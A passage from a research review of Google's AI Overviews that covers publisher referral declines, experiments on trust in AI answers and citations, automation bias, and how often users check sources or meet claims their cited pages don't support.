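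None of these percentages is a loss of total traffic. Digiday's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs* reports that the *Mail*'s search director said the effect of an 80–90% fall was not "catastrophic", because many of the terms the newspaper cares about produce no AI Overview. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, reports that AI Overviews affected 11–12% of the *Mail*'s most valuable terms in Britain in 2025. If each term brought in the same traffic, an 89% loss on 12% of them would reduce search visits by about 11%. Digiday counted AI Overviews on 32 of the newspaper's top 100 terms, which would make the loss about 28%.

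Counts of total referrals avoid this problem but have no comparison group. Chartbeat, which sells audience data to publishers, found that Google Search sent hundreds of them 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than a year before. That was twice the previous year's fall (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Ziff Davis, a large, publicly traded American publisher, reports a fall of about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

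If the experiment is a good guide, AI Overviews alone can't explain falls this large. Suppose the share of searches with an AI Overview rose over the year from 18% to 42%, as the samples from Pew and from Agarwal and Sen suggest, and each overview removed 40% of the clicks from its search. Visits would go from 93% to 83% of their level without AI Overviews, a drop of about 10%. This estimate is rough and leaves out phones, but most of a 40% fall still needs another explanation, such as AI Mode, chatbots or changes in ranking.

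*Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) also reports Chartbeat figures showing that direct visits and visits from privately shared links grew, so people hadn't simply lost interest in the news. But referrals from Google Discover also declined, and AI Overviews can't have displaced those clicks because Discover is a feed of suggested articles with no search query or results page.

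Similarweb's numbers are weaker still, since they are an outside firm's estimates rather than the sites' own logs. The firm estimates that American visits from organic search fell from over 2.3 billion in July 2024 to 1.8 billion in June 2025. One of its analysts warned Digiday against reading much into a change over a single month. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) gives Similarweb's figures for individual outlets, which range from a 30% yearly fall for CNN to around 40% for Business Insider and HuffPost. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* notes that the *Wall Street Journal* saw no similar fall in search traffic, so an average across publishers may describe few of them well.

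### How many of the missing visits were checks

Checking an AI answer by opening a source from the results page counts as a visit, so the number of visits is an upper limit on that kind of checking. In the randomized experiment, 27 of every 100 searches with an AI Overview led to another site, compared with 46 when the researchers hid the overview. People could therefore have checked the overview this way in at most 27 of every 100 searches that showed one.

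The number of people who check sources may be far below the limit. If three people in 100 used to compare sources and three still do, checking hasn't changed, even though the limit has dropped from 46 to 27. The limit also applies only to all websites combined, because a reader who skips Wikipedia may have opened a health agency's page instead. A reader who types the agency's address from memory has also checked the answer, but without a referral from Google.

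Traffic to a page can stay level while its readers' reasons for visiting change, if people who doubt the AI answer replace those who used to visit out of curiosity. On Reddit, someone who asks a community whether Google's answer is right adds to the comment count.

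## Whether people trust the AI answer more than the links below it

Many people tell researchers they trust AI answers less than ordinary search results, yet they look at the AI answer first and usually stop there. Part of this conflict comes from how trust is measured. Most studies measure trust in AI generally or in a single answer shown alone, and very few have people compare an AI answer with the links directly below it. Publishers' traffic records also can't show whether the people who stopped at an AI answer believed it.

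### The same text with and without an AI label

In the largest experiment on stated trust, Li and Aral tested 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024, about six weeks before Google made AI Overviews the default in the United States. Each person read answers to nine set queries, one per page, with text taken from Google's AI Overviews. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime. The other four included how often adults need vaccines and what governments do to fight inflation.

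After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was on seven-point scales. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also said how willing they were to share the answer with a friend interested in the subject.

The researchers randomly divided people into six groups of about 800. One group saw the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet and was told that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI answer with one addition. This table shows how the average ratings differed from those for the plain AI answer.

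| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust (7-point scale) | Willingness to share (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as traditional search | +0.04 (may be chance) | +0.14 |
| References with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours marking well and poorly supported statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 (may be chance) | +0.02 (may be chance) |
| Google's explanation of how the system works | −0.01 (may be chance) | +0.01 (may be chance) |

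Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the gap is only 0.04 of a point. Their main analysis used 44,343 ratings and didn't adjust for each person giving nine of them. A generally trusting person will give nine high ratings, so those nine carry less information than ratings from nine different people. As a check, the researchers randomly reassigned people to groups 500 times, and a gap this large appeared by chance 27% of the time. The AI label may lower trust slightly, but a drop of even a fifth of a point would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of this size.

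The effect on sharing was more than three times as large and passed the same check. People seem to hold an AI answer to a higher standard when they would share it under their own name.

Both groups in the main comparison saw a complete answer in a box, with no list of results underneath. The researchers varied labels and cues but never the answer's position, so the experiment can't show whether people trust an answer more because it is at the top. They also warned everyone at the start that some of the information might be fictitious, which may have made people suspicious of both versions and reduced the difference between them.

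References raised trust by 0.09 of a point. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. This lowered trust by 0.02, which could easily be chance, probably because few people noticed the bad link. Participants spent more time on the first answer than on later ones, but even in the first answer a bad link made no clear difference to trust. The other links in those answers still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every reference were invented.

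Two of Google's answers were wrong before the researchers changed anything. The answer on fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation, and it cited an article about deflation. References still raised trust in that answer. A reader could have spotted the problem from the cited article's title alone.

The results for colour need more caution than the paper's summary suggests. Green marked statements where Google had found similar content, and orange marked those where it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and some had only orange, but none had only green. Trust was 0.34 of a point lower with orange alone than with both. If the two versions were about equally common, the two-colour version must have had almost no effect on trust, although Li and Aral say that both versions lowered it. Without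 an all-green version, they couldn't test whether signs of confidence alone make people more wary.

People who trusted the AI answers more spent less time on them, which Li and Aral take as a possible sign of less critical reading. The correlation is very weak. Each extra point of trust went with about one second less on a page that took roughly 50 seconds, and trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time. People may also read faster when they already know the subject and can see that the answer is right. Clicks rose slightly with trust, but the count included the clicks people made to enter their ratings, and most of the AI answers had no links to open.

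### What top placement did to belief before AI Overviews

*The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments, with 4,556 undecided voters, on whether the order of search results can change opinions. In four of them, Americans used a mock search engine to learn about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some participants saw pages favouring one candidate ranked first, while others saw a mixed ranking. Before and after searching, participants said whom they would vote for.

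The researchers measured the effect as

(supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

where "supporters" are the people who would vote for the candidate favoured by their ranking. In the experiment with 2,100 Americans online, the result was about 37%. If 50 people in 100 had supported that candidate beforehand, about 69 would have done so afterwards. In the fifth experiment, 2,150 voters in India searched for information about the candidates in their own 2014 general election, and the result was about 11%, equivalent to a rise from 50 supporters to about 55.

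The drop from 37% to 11% suggests that ranking has less influence on people who already know something about the subject. Even the Indian figure may overstate the effect on an election, because the researchers asked for opinions right after a single search. Voters normally have weeks to hear the other side from friends, newspapers and campaigns.

The experiments are good evidence that position can affect belief, but they don't show that people find a page more credible when it is higher up, because a biased ranking also changes which pages people read. Someone who opens three articles praising one candidate may end up preferring that candidate, even if she would have trusted the articles just as much further down the list. An AI answer could affect belief in the same way, by being the only thing people read.

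Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested direct answers on 1,736 Americans in *The answer bot effect*, again using the Australian candidates. A slanted answer box above the results shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6% on the same measure. People who saw the box also spent less time searching and clicked fewer results. In another experiment, people asked a simulated version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, their questions. A single slanted answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same slant shifted them by more than 65%.

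The voice assistant's answers could change opinions even though there was no results page below them. This suggests that an answer can be persuasive because it is direct and presented without opposing views. Placing an answer at the top may matter mainly because it keeps people from reaching results that contradict it.

These shifts probably overstate the effect of AI Overviews. The participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, and the researchers wrote the answers to favour one side. Google shows AI Overviews for relatively few political searches, and an overview is more likely to list several positions than to recommend a candidate. The results apply better to subjects people have no opinion about yet, such as an unfamiliar medicine or a product they have never bought.

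Featured snippets are a closer comparison because they give factual answers at the top of Google's own page. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (2022), Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler found that people could trust a snippet enough to reverse what they had believed before, even when the snippet was wrong. This finding is directly relevant to the displacement view's concern about errors. But snippets lack the AI label that puts some people off. A snippet also both provides an answer and fills the top position, so its influence may come from either.

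Li and Aral's ratings measure stated trust, and none of this other research measures quite the same thing. A change in opinion is closer to reliance, and the "trust bias" in models of clicking differs from both.

### What people say about AI answers now

The Melbourne eye-tracking study is one of the few in which people used both an AI answer and the links below it, then compared them. At the end of the session, Allawati and colleagues asked the 36 participants in writing which they found more trustworthy and which more useful, and 33 replied.

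| | AI Overview | Links | Neither or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| More useful | 15 | 12 | 6 |

With so few people, 15 against 12 is not evidence of a real preference either way. Only two participants chose opposite sides on the two questions, although the totals look reversed. Most of those whose answers differed took a side on one question and were neutral on the other. For example, one participant was neutral about trust but preferred the AI Overview for its short summary, because reading the other results took time.

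Some participants distrusted the AI Overview because a machine had written it, while others worried that it might misrepresent its sources or leave out context. Four were concerned that it didn't cite any sources. The copies used in the study had no citation links, so people might have trusted real AI Overviews more. The tasks also left out health and politics, where people might have been warier.

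Nearly everyone who trusted the AI Overview more mentioned its convenience. One said that at least there was no need to open the web page. Convenience isn't evidence that an answer is accurate, so these responses suggest that people don't always separate trusting a tool from liking it when they answer a survey.

National surveys find similarly divided opinions. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, in August 2025, 53% of Americans who had seen such summaries had at least some trust in them, and 46% had little or none. Only 6% trusted them a lot. 20% called the summaries extremely or very useful, and 52% called them somewhat useful. Trust was higher among people with upper incomes (63%) than among those with lower incomes (50%). It was almost the same among Republicans (54%) and Democrats (53%), whereas Li and Aral had found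 Republicans more trusting. The trust figures are from 2025, and Eddy reports that people now say they see the summaries more often.

Other surveys give much lower figures. *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (Jarboe, 2026) reports YouGov polling in which the United States ranked last of 19 markets for trust in AI search. Trust in search engines was 40 percentage points higher. According to Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that a fifth of people across the countries surveyed trusted answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted the news in general. In Britain, 6% trusted chatbot answers.

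These numbers don't necessarily contradict Pew's. Pew counted "some" trust as trust and asked only people who had seen the summaries. The Reuters Institute asked about chatbots, and "AI search" can mean a chatbot as well as an AI Overview. People may also think of an AI Overview as part of Google and might therefore rate it higher than a separate product with "AI" in its name. Of the three questions, only Pew's was clearly about summaries on results pages, and Pew didn't ask people to compare them with the links.

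People's general opinions about AI are a poor guide to whether they read its answers. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 60% of Americans said they read AI summaries in search, even though more people expected AI to harm society than to help it. An earlier YouGov poll of 1,167 American adults, in February 2025, found that only 21% wanted AI summaries as the default way to present search results.

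Using AI Overviews for another two weeks doesn't seem to change these attitudes much. In the randomized experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked people to rate their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5 before and after the two weeks. The average started at about 3.4 in every group. It ended at 3.3 for people who had seen AI Overviews as usual and 3.2 for those whose AI Overviews had been hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. The people sent to AI Mode also ended at 3.2, although they were much less satisfied with Google Search than the other groups.

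This is some evidence that seeing AI answers at the top of the page doesn't steadily raise trust in them. But almost everyone had used Google with AI Overviews before the experiment, and two weeks without them was short by comparison. The question was also about AI-generated information online, so people may have been thinking of fake pictures or chatbots. They could become more confident about Google's answers to everyday questions without changing their view of AI as a whole.

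### Why people stop at answers they say they doubt

The apparent paradox could arise partly from comparing different people. If people who distrust AI answers ignore them and open links, while those who trust them stop reading, then everyone's behavior is consistent with their trust. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen offers a way to test this. The table gives approximate clicks per search on searches with an AI Overview, calculated from their regression by assuming that the two groups made equal numbers of these searches.

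| Trust in AI-generated information beforehand | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden | Fall caused by the AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 out of 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 45% |
| 3 or lower | 0.43 | 0.62 | 31% |

With the AI Overview hidden, the more trusting and less trusting groups clicked about equally often. With it shown, the more trusting group clicked less than the other, so stated trust does seem to go with behavior. But the difference between the two groups' declines could be due to chance, and the less trusting group still clicked almost a third less than when the overview was hidden. That group includes people who gave a neutral 3 as well as sceptics, but its decline is hard to explain if people stop at AI answers only when they trust AI.

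A reader can reasonably stop at an AI answer that she finds less credible than the links below it, as long as she finds it credible enough. By the rule given earlier, checking is worthwhile only when p × d × L > c. A trust rating mostly reflects p, the chance that the answer is wrong, while the decision to stop also depends on the time a visit takes and the loss from a mistake. In the earlier example, with one answer in 20 wrong, checking was worthwhile only if a mistake would cause more than 40 minutes of trouble. For a doubtful reader who expects one in five to be wrong, the threshold falls to ten minutes, so even she can stop at the AI answer if she only wants to know how long a film lasts.

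Convenience is the best-supported explanation. The Melbourne participants repeatedly cited it, including some who didn't find the AI Overview more trustworthy. In the Agarwal and Sen experiment, clicks fell more among people comfortable with AI tools, which also suggests that convenience is the reason.

People whose AI Overviews were hidden found Google just as easy to use, which suggests that convenience isn't why people leave links unopened. But an AI Overview could still keep someone from opening a link by saving them a few seconds, too little to change how they later rate Google's ease of use.

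In a May 2025 Morning Consult survey, 10% of American adults said they only ever refer to the AI summary, and 18% said they usually refer to it but sometimes scroll further down. The largest group, 31%, said they use the summary about as often as they scroll to the results. These answers are compatible with the low click rates, because people can scroll through the links without opening one. People may also have described what they think they should do.

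Low stakes would also explain stopping, but the evidence is indirect. None of these experiments gave people the same AI answer while varying how much they could lose if it was wrong. Li and Aral chose serious subjects, but they paid participants the same amount however well they judged the answers, and nobody was deciding whether to get a vaccine. Their sharing result comes closest to a test. An AI label had little or no effect on trust, but it made people less willing to send the answer to a friend, where an error might embarrass them or mislead someone else. People may tolerate some doubt when only they will see the answer, or they may think that sending AI text to a friend is lazy or impolite even when it is accurate.

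People may also trust the AI answer partly because they trust the search engine's brand. They have used Google for years, and the researchers who reordered students' search results in the 2000s attributed the students' preference for high links to trust in Google's ranking. The 40-point gap that Jarboe reports suggests that people trust Google enough for some of that trust to carry over to the answer. Trust in the brand could also explain why the label made so little difference in Li and Aral's experiment, since they introduced all participants to Google's AI Overviews beforehand and used Google's design for both versions of the answer.

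However, their experiment is a poor test of the brand because Google's name appeared in every group. Google's explanation of how it uses high-quality web results didn't raise trust on average either, though it did among people who had never used generative AI. In Melbourne, some participants trusted the AI Overview because it summarised content from real websites, so trust may come more from the sources than from Google. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same AI answer under Google's name and under an unfamiliar search engine's name, with and without the names of the cited sites.

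People's reasons for stopping at the AI answer matter most when the question is serious. Someone who usually stops there because little is at stake will probably open a source when she asks about a child's medicine, but someone who stops because she trusts Google may not. If she stops to save effort, whether she opens a source depends on how easy it is to open and read.

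## Whether people check the AI answer

On Google's results pages, people open a cited source for about one in a hundred AI Overviews. In experiments, they look at a source for between a tenth and nearly two-thirds of AI answers. There is little evidence of how often people compared sources before AI answers appeared, so these figures don't show that AI answers have made people check less.

People may leave an AI answer unchecked because a mistake wouldn't matter much. They may also stop looking because a machine has supplied an answer, a tendency called automation bias. Most of what psychologists know about that bias comes from studies of pilots, doctors and people in flight simulators.

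### Errors of omission and commission

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in the 1990s as a mental shortcut in which people use a machine's output instead of gathering and weighing information. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid tended to miss events it didn't warn them about. They also followed its wrong instructions when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

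An error of omission is missing something because an automated system didn't show it. Suppose someone asks Google whether ibuprofen helps with a headache. The AI answer covers the dose and the risk of an upset stomach but leaves out that ibuprofen can interact with some blood pressure medicines, including one she takes. A search result further down has the warning, but she doesn't read that far.

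An error of commission is acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a user makes this error if she sets out for a shop at eight because the AI answer gives its closing time as nine, even though the extract below the answer, from the shop's own site, gives six.

Citation links are more useful for catching false statements than omissions. A reader who compares each sentence about ibuprofen with its source may find that every sentence is correct and still not learn about a warning the answer left out, unless the source mentions it.

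In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. People watch a machine less closely when they have several things to do, especially if it seldom fails. Their checks rarely find a problem, so they shift their attention to tasks where it seems more useful. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

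Checking less is sensible up to a point. Under the rule given earlier, a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. A good record lowers p, the chance that the answer is wrong, and a heavy workload raises c, the burden of visiting the source. A low rate of checking is therefore evidence of automation bias only if people skip worthwhile checks.

### From cockpits and clinics to search

People who ignore the web pages below an AI answer may be deciding that checking isn't worth the effort, more than failing to pay attention. A pilot has to watch the instruments for hours while doing other work, and has a duty to notice when something is wrong. Someone searching Google has one short task and usually isn't accountable to anyone for getting it right. The students in the flight simulator also had reliable instruments to check against, whereas a search user has to compare the AI answer with web pages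 that may be wrong too.

Search users also get less feedback than pilots, who may soon discover that a warning was false. Someone who reads the wrong date for a battle may never find out. People do react to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used the tool less.

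People seem to learn little from experience when errors are harder to see. In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot answered three of the six questions wrongly, but participants were no more likely to visit other websites on later questions than on earlier ones. People can therefore trust AI answers even after being misled by them often. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), one survey respondent used to check AI results but had come to trust them after using AI for a long time. The answers might have been accurate, or the respondent might not have noticed the errors.

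The closest clinical evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. The physicians also judged whether the sources cited with each answer supported it. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they found no supporting source, but only 35% of the time when they found at least one.

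The source may not account for the whole drop, because wrong answers with convincing sources may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. But the participants were medically trained and had looked at the sources, and they still accepted many wrong answers. Members of the public know less medicine, so they may do worse even if they check.

### How often people look at a source

The figures in this table come from very different situations. "At least once" means at any point in the study.

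| Study | What counted as looking at a source | Share of AI answers | Share of people who did so at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a citation link in an AI Overview | about 1% | – |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation number | 10% | 42% |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT | about 12% | – |
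| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Clicking a source link | 26% | 39% |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Opening any website other than an AI tool | 55% | 68% |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud sessions | Clicking a source link | 64% | – |

People check AI answers more when the situation resembles a test. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a checking rate of 64% among 16 people who described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT to find correct answers. In the same researchers' online experiment, where nobody was listening, the rate was 26%. The participants in *The Decision to Verify* had installed software that recorded the sites they visited, earned a small bonus for accuracy, and had a "Web Search" button below every answer. Many people dropped out when they learned about the software, so those who stayed may not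 be typical.

People who are asked to judge the accuracy of AI answers don't always check the sources. The study of references asked 12 undergraduates to judge accuracy while trying nine AI systems with questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Even for ChatGPT, whose references got the most engagement, students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked about 12%. The students may have already known some of the answers, and the sample is too small for the differences between systems to mean much.

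Surveys suggest more checking than click records do, and the last column of the table helps explain why. Of 890 people who told Kelley and colleagues whether they check generative AI output, 75% said they do so at least sometimes. That can be true even if they check one answer in 50. Some also counted reading the text over for tone or grammar. A smaller group, 25%, described comparing the output with other sources. The May 2025 survey covered generative AI in general, including chatbots people use for work, where a mistake can embarrass them. Google employees were among its authors.

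People who said they don't check often gave good reasons. Some used AI only for entertainment, and others said checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they know. Checking only in those cases would catch obvious errors, such as advice to eat rocks, but would miss a wrong dose that looks plausible.

### Citations that reassure people who don't open them

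In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are unrelated to the answer. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to pages that Google returned for the reply, while others saw citations to pages from earlier participants' questions.

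Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so a single citation seems to have produced most of the increase in trust.

The researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 of a point, while random ones raised it by only about 0.13. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Li and Aral also found that references raised trust even when the links were bad, but in both experiments most people never discovered the problem with the links.

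Participants saw each citation as a number and had to move the mouse over it to see the address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers. Counting this as checking is generous, because an address shows where a claim is supposed to come from but not whether the page supports it. Some of the 193 may also have been accidents. Of the people with five citations, 58% moved the mouse over at least one, compared with 25% of those with a single citation, which may partly be because five numbers are easier to touch by mistake.

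### What happens when the answer is wrong

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of sport utility vehicles for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. About half the participants used a search engine that returned links. The rest used an AI tool that wrote an answer and gave no links. It was based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT.

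On the first four pairs, where the AI tool was mostly right, 95% of its users chose correctly, compared with 92% of people using ordinary search. The AI tool's users took 1.6 minutes per pair, while people using ordinary search took 3.4. The researchers picked the fifth pair because the tool tended to give one vehicle's cargo space with the back seats up, though the task called for seats down. On that pair, only 47% of the AI tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

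Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked only one question about the fifth pair of vehicles. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 accepted it. The 24 of the 51 who chose correctly had received correct answers, mostly because they worded their questions differently. Nobody who saw the wrong measurement asked about it again, although it was oddly small for such a large vehicle. Afterwards, both groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

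These results look very much like automation bias after a run of good answers. But the ordinary searchers didn't face the same error, so their 93% doesn't show that they would have caught it. They may have done better only because they read correct pages. The AI users also had no links to open and no organic results below the answer, whereas a Google user would have had both.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, the researchers coloured the AI tool's measurements by the model's confidence. On the pair where the tool tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, compared with 53% when low-confidence numbers were red and 58% when high-confidence numbers were also green. The colours also prompted people to ask follow-up questions. Among people in the two colour groups whose first question covered the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up when the answer was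 right, and 15 of 31 did on the harder pair. In the group without colours, the figure was 2 of 19 in both cases.

So people can check much more when something on the page gives them a reason. But in this experiment, anyone who asked again was unusually likely to get the correct answer, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the harder pair. On Google, a reworded question may produce the same mistake.

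In an online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers gave its answers an explanation, three working links, both or neither. An AI Overview is most like the version with both. When an answer with both was wrong, 77% of participants agreed with it, compared with 83% when a wrong answer had an explanation but no links.

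Participants clicked sources for 22% of the wrong answers of this kind and 25% of the right ones, so an error didn't make them more likely to check. *The Decision to Verify* found the same with its chatbot. Of its 199 participants, 82 visited other websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Most participants therefore seem to have had a fixed policy, rather than adjusting their checking to the question as they would under the conditional view. The questions were all trivia with the same small reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the same people would behave differently with a question about medicine.

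Checking also failed often. Among participants in Kim's experiment who clicked a source after a wrong answer, 37% ended with the right one, compared with 24% of those who had links and didn't click. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who opened more websites were no more accurate. The researchers had taken each wrong answer from common mistakes in search results, such as the claim that elephants, rather than dolphins, were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, so participants could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. The paper also cites experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

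If readers catch only a small share of errors by opening a page, they lose less by skipping it than the displacement view implies. More clicks on sources also wouldn't necessarily leave them better informed.

### Why people who check report less trust

In Ding's experiment, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On this account, people check an answer's citations because they doubt the answer.

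However, people rated each answer after they'd had the chance to look at its citations, so checking may have lowered their trust. Or some people may be both more suspicious and more curious about sources. The researchers assigned citations at random, but participants chose whether to inspect them, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

*The Decision to Verify* has a similar problem. It reports that "existing" trust in chatbots predicted less checking, but it measured that trust after the six questions. People who checked other sources while answering had more chances to find out that the chatbot was often wrong.

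Kim's data can partly separate doubt from discovery, because participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well the AI system justified each answer.

| AI answer | Rating by people who clicked a source | Rating by people who didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.04 | 5.29 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 4.08 | 4.87 | −0.79 |

The gap was three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. People clicked equally often on both, so the gap should have been about the same if they clicked only because they were already doubtful. The sources were mostly accurate, so reading them probably lowered some people's opinion of answers the sources contradicted. The smaller gap for right answers is more likely to come from prior doubt. This isn't conclusive, because the people who clicked on wrong answers may have been better at noticing errors.

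Checking one bad citation doesn't seem to damage trust for long. In Ding's experiment, people who inspected a random citation rated later answers about the same as before. They may not have realised that the citation was irrelevant, or they may have judged each answer separately.

To test directly whether checking sources improves people's judgment, researchers could ask a randomly chosen group to open a source before rating an answer. If this group gave lower ratings than other participants only when the source contradicted the answer, checking would be improving their judgment. Lower ratings even when the source agreed would mean the request itself was making them suspicious.

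### How much people checked before AI answers

Supporters of the service view can reply that few people compared sources before AI answers either. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a rough upper limit on how often people did. When their software hid the AI Overview, 46 of every 100 searches led to at least one click, and those searches produced 62 clicks. That leaves 16 extra clicks, so at most 16 searches in 100 involved opening a second page.

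With the AI Overview visible, the same calculation gives at most 10. Readers could have compared a single page with the extracts on the results page, but they can't have opened and compared two pages in many searches.

Someone who has read an AI answer needs to open only one page to compare two accounts, so at most 27 in 100 searches, the share that led to another site, could have involved a comparison. Without the AI Overview, they would have needed a second page or a useful extract. On this measure, the upper limit was higher with the AI Overview than without it. The actual rate of comparison may still have been lower, since many of the people who clicked probably wanted to read further or skipped the AI answer.

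Extra clicks are a crude measure of source checking, because a second click may be a repeat visit to the same page and people also compare sources over several searches. Low click rates also predate AI answers. Two decades ago, students in a study by Joachims and colleagues clicked 0.80 times per query when their results were left in Google's order.

*The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 experiment in which people who had an AI system to help with medical questions consulted other sources less and gave fewer correct answers than people without it. The people without the system had to look something up to answer at all, so their visits to websites weren't necessarily checks and don't give a reliable baseline for source checking. The lower accuracy of the people with AI is a better reason for concern than their lower use of other sources.

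People can also check an AI answer by reading the links without opening them. Participants in the Melbourne eye-tracking study spent 15 seconds on the links, which is long enough to read about 60 words, or perhaps two or three extracts. An attentive reader could notice if an extract gave a different number from the AI answer. Agreement would be less informative, because many of the linked pages are also the answer's sources.

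The displacement view could still be right if people read extracts less carefully once they have an AI answer. Before AI answers, a person who read three extracts was choosing between them and had to notice what each page offered. Someone who already has an answer may glance at the same extracts only to see whether they look familiar. To tell these two kinds of reading apart, researchers would have to ask people afterwards whether they had noticed a disagreement.

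### Whether the top position reduces checking

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that people use to get something done, such as customer service chatbots and medical assistants. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance, and trying to verify an answer from succeeding. Nearly all of the 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification. None compares how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content, such as medical advice and film times, within the same experiment.

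Blanchard and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet shown whether such systems make people less careful than ordinary search does. Their review mainly covers systems that speak for an organisation, but the same question is unanswered for AI Overviews. The experiments with planted errors described above used chatbots or purpose-built search tools, which usually showed one answer with no list of results beneath it.

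*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) placed an AI summary at the top of the search results for some people and in the middle for others, and measured their attitudes, intentions and support for policies. Among people with high trust in AI, summaries that emphasised benefits changed attitudes and intentions more at the top than in the middle. Summaries that emphasised harms did not show this pattern. The evidence is thin even for summaries that emphasised benefits. The researchers tested whether the effect of position depended on trust for three outcomes and two kinds of summary, and none of the six results was statistically significant.

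A person's opinion can change without any change in how much she checks, so this doesn't show whether top placement discourages checking. None of the experiments described here both randomizes the AI answer's position and records whether people compare the answer with a source. Counting clicks wouldn't be enough. If the answer moved below the third link, more people would probably open that link before reaching the answer, and visits would rise even if nobody was checking anything.

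## How often an unchecked AI answer misleads

Skipping the source harms a reader only when the AI answer is wrong, so the harm from less checking depends on how often the answers are wrong and on which questions. Some researchers have compared AI Overviews with the pages they cite, and others with answers known to be correct. The two methods can give very different results, because an answer can be correct even if the cited pages don't support it, or wrong because it repeats a mistake from them.

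### Claims that the cited pages don't support

Xu and colleagues ran the largest comparison of AI Overviews with the sources they cite, using the answers to their 55,393 trending queries. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each answer into single factual claims, so a sentence naming three channels that will broadcast a sports event became three claims. The model then compared each of the 98,020 claims with the full text of every page the answer cited and gave it one of five labels.

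| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | The time the Oscars ceremony would end |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% | The release year of the film *Good Grief* |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source describes a loop around it) |
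| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | The ticket site AXS sells Coachella tickets |

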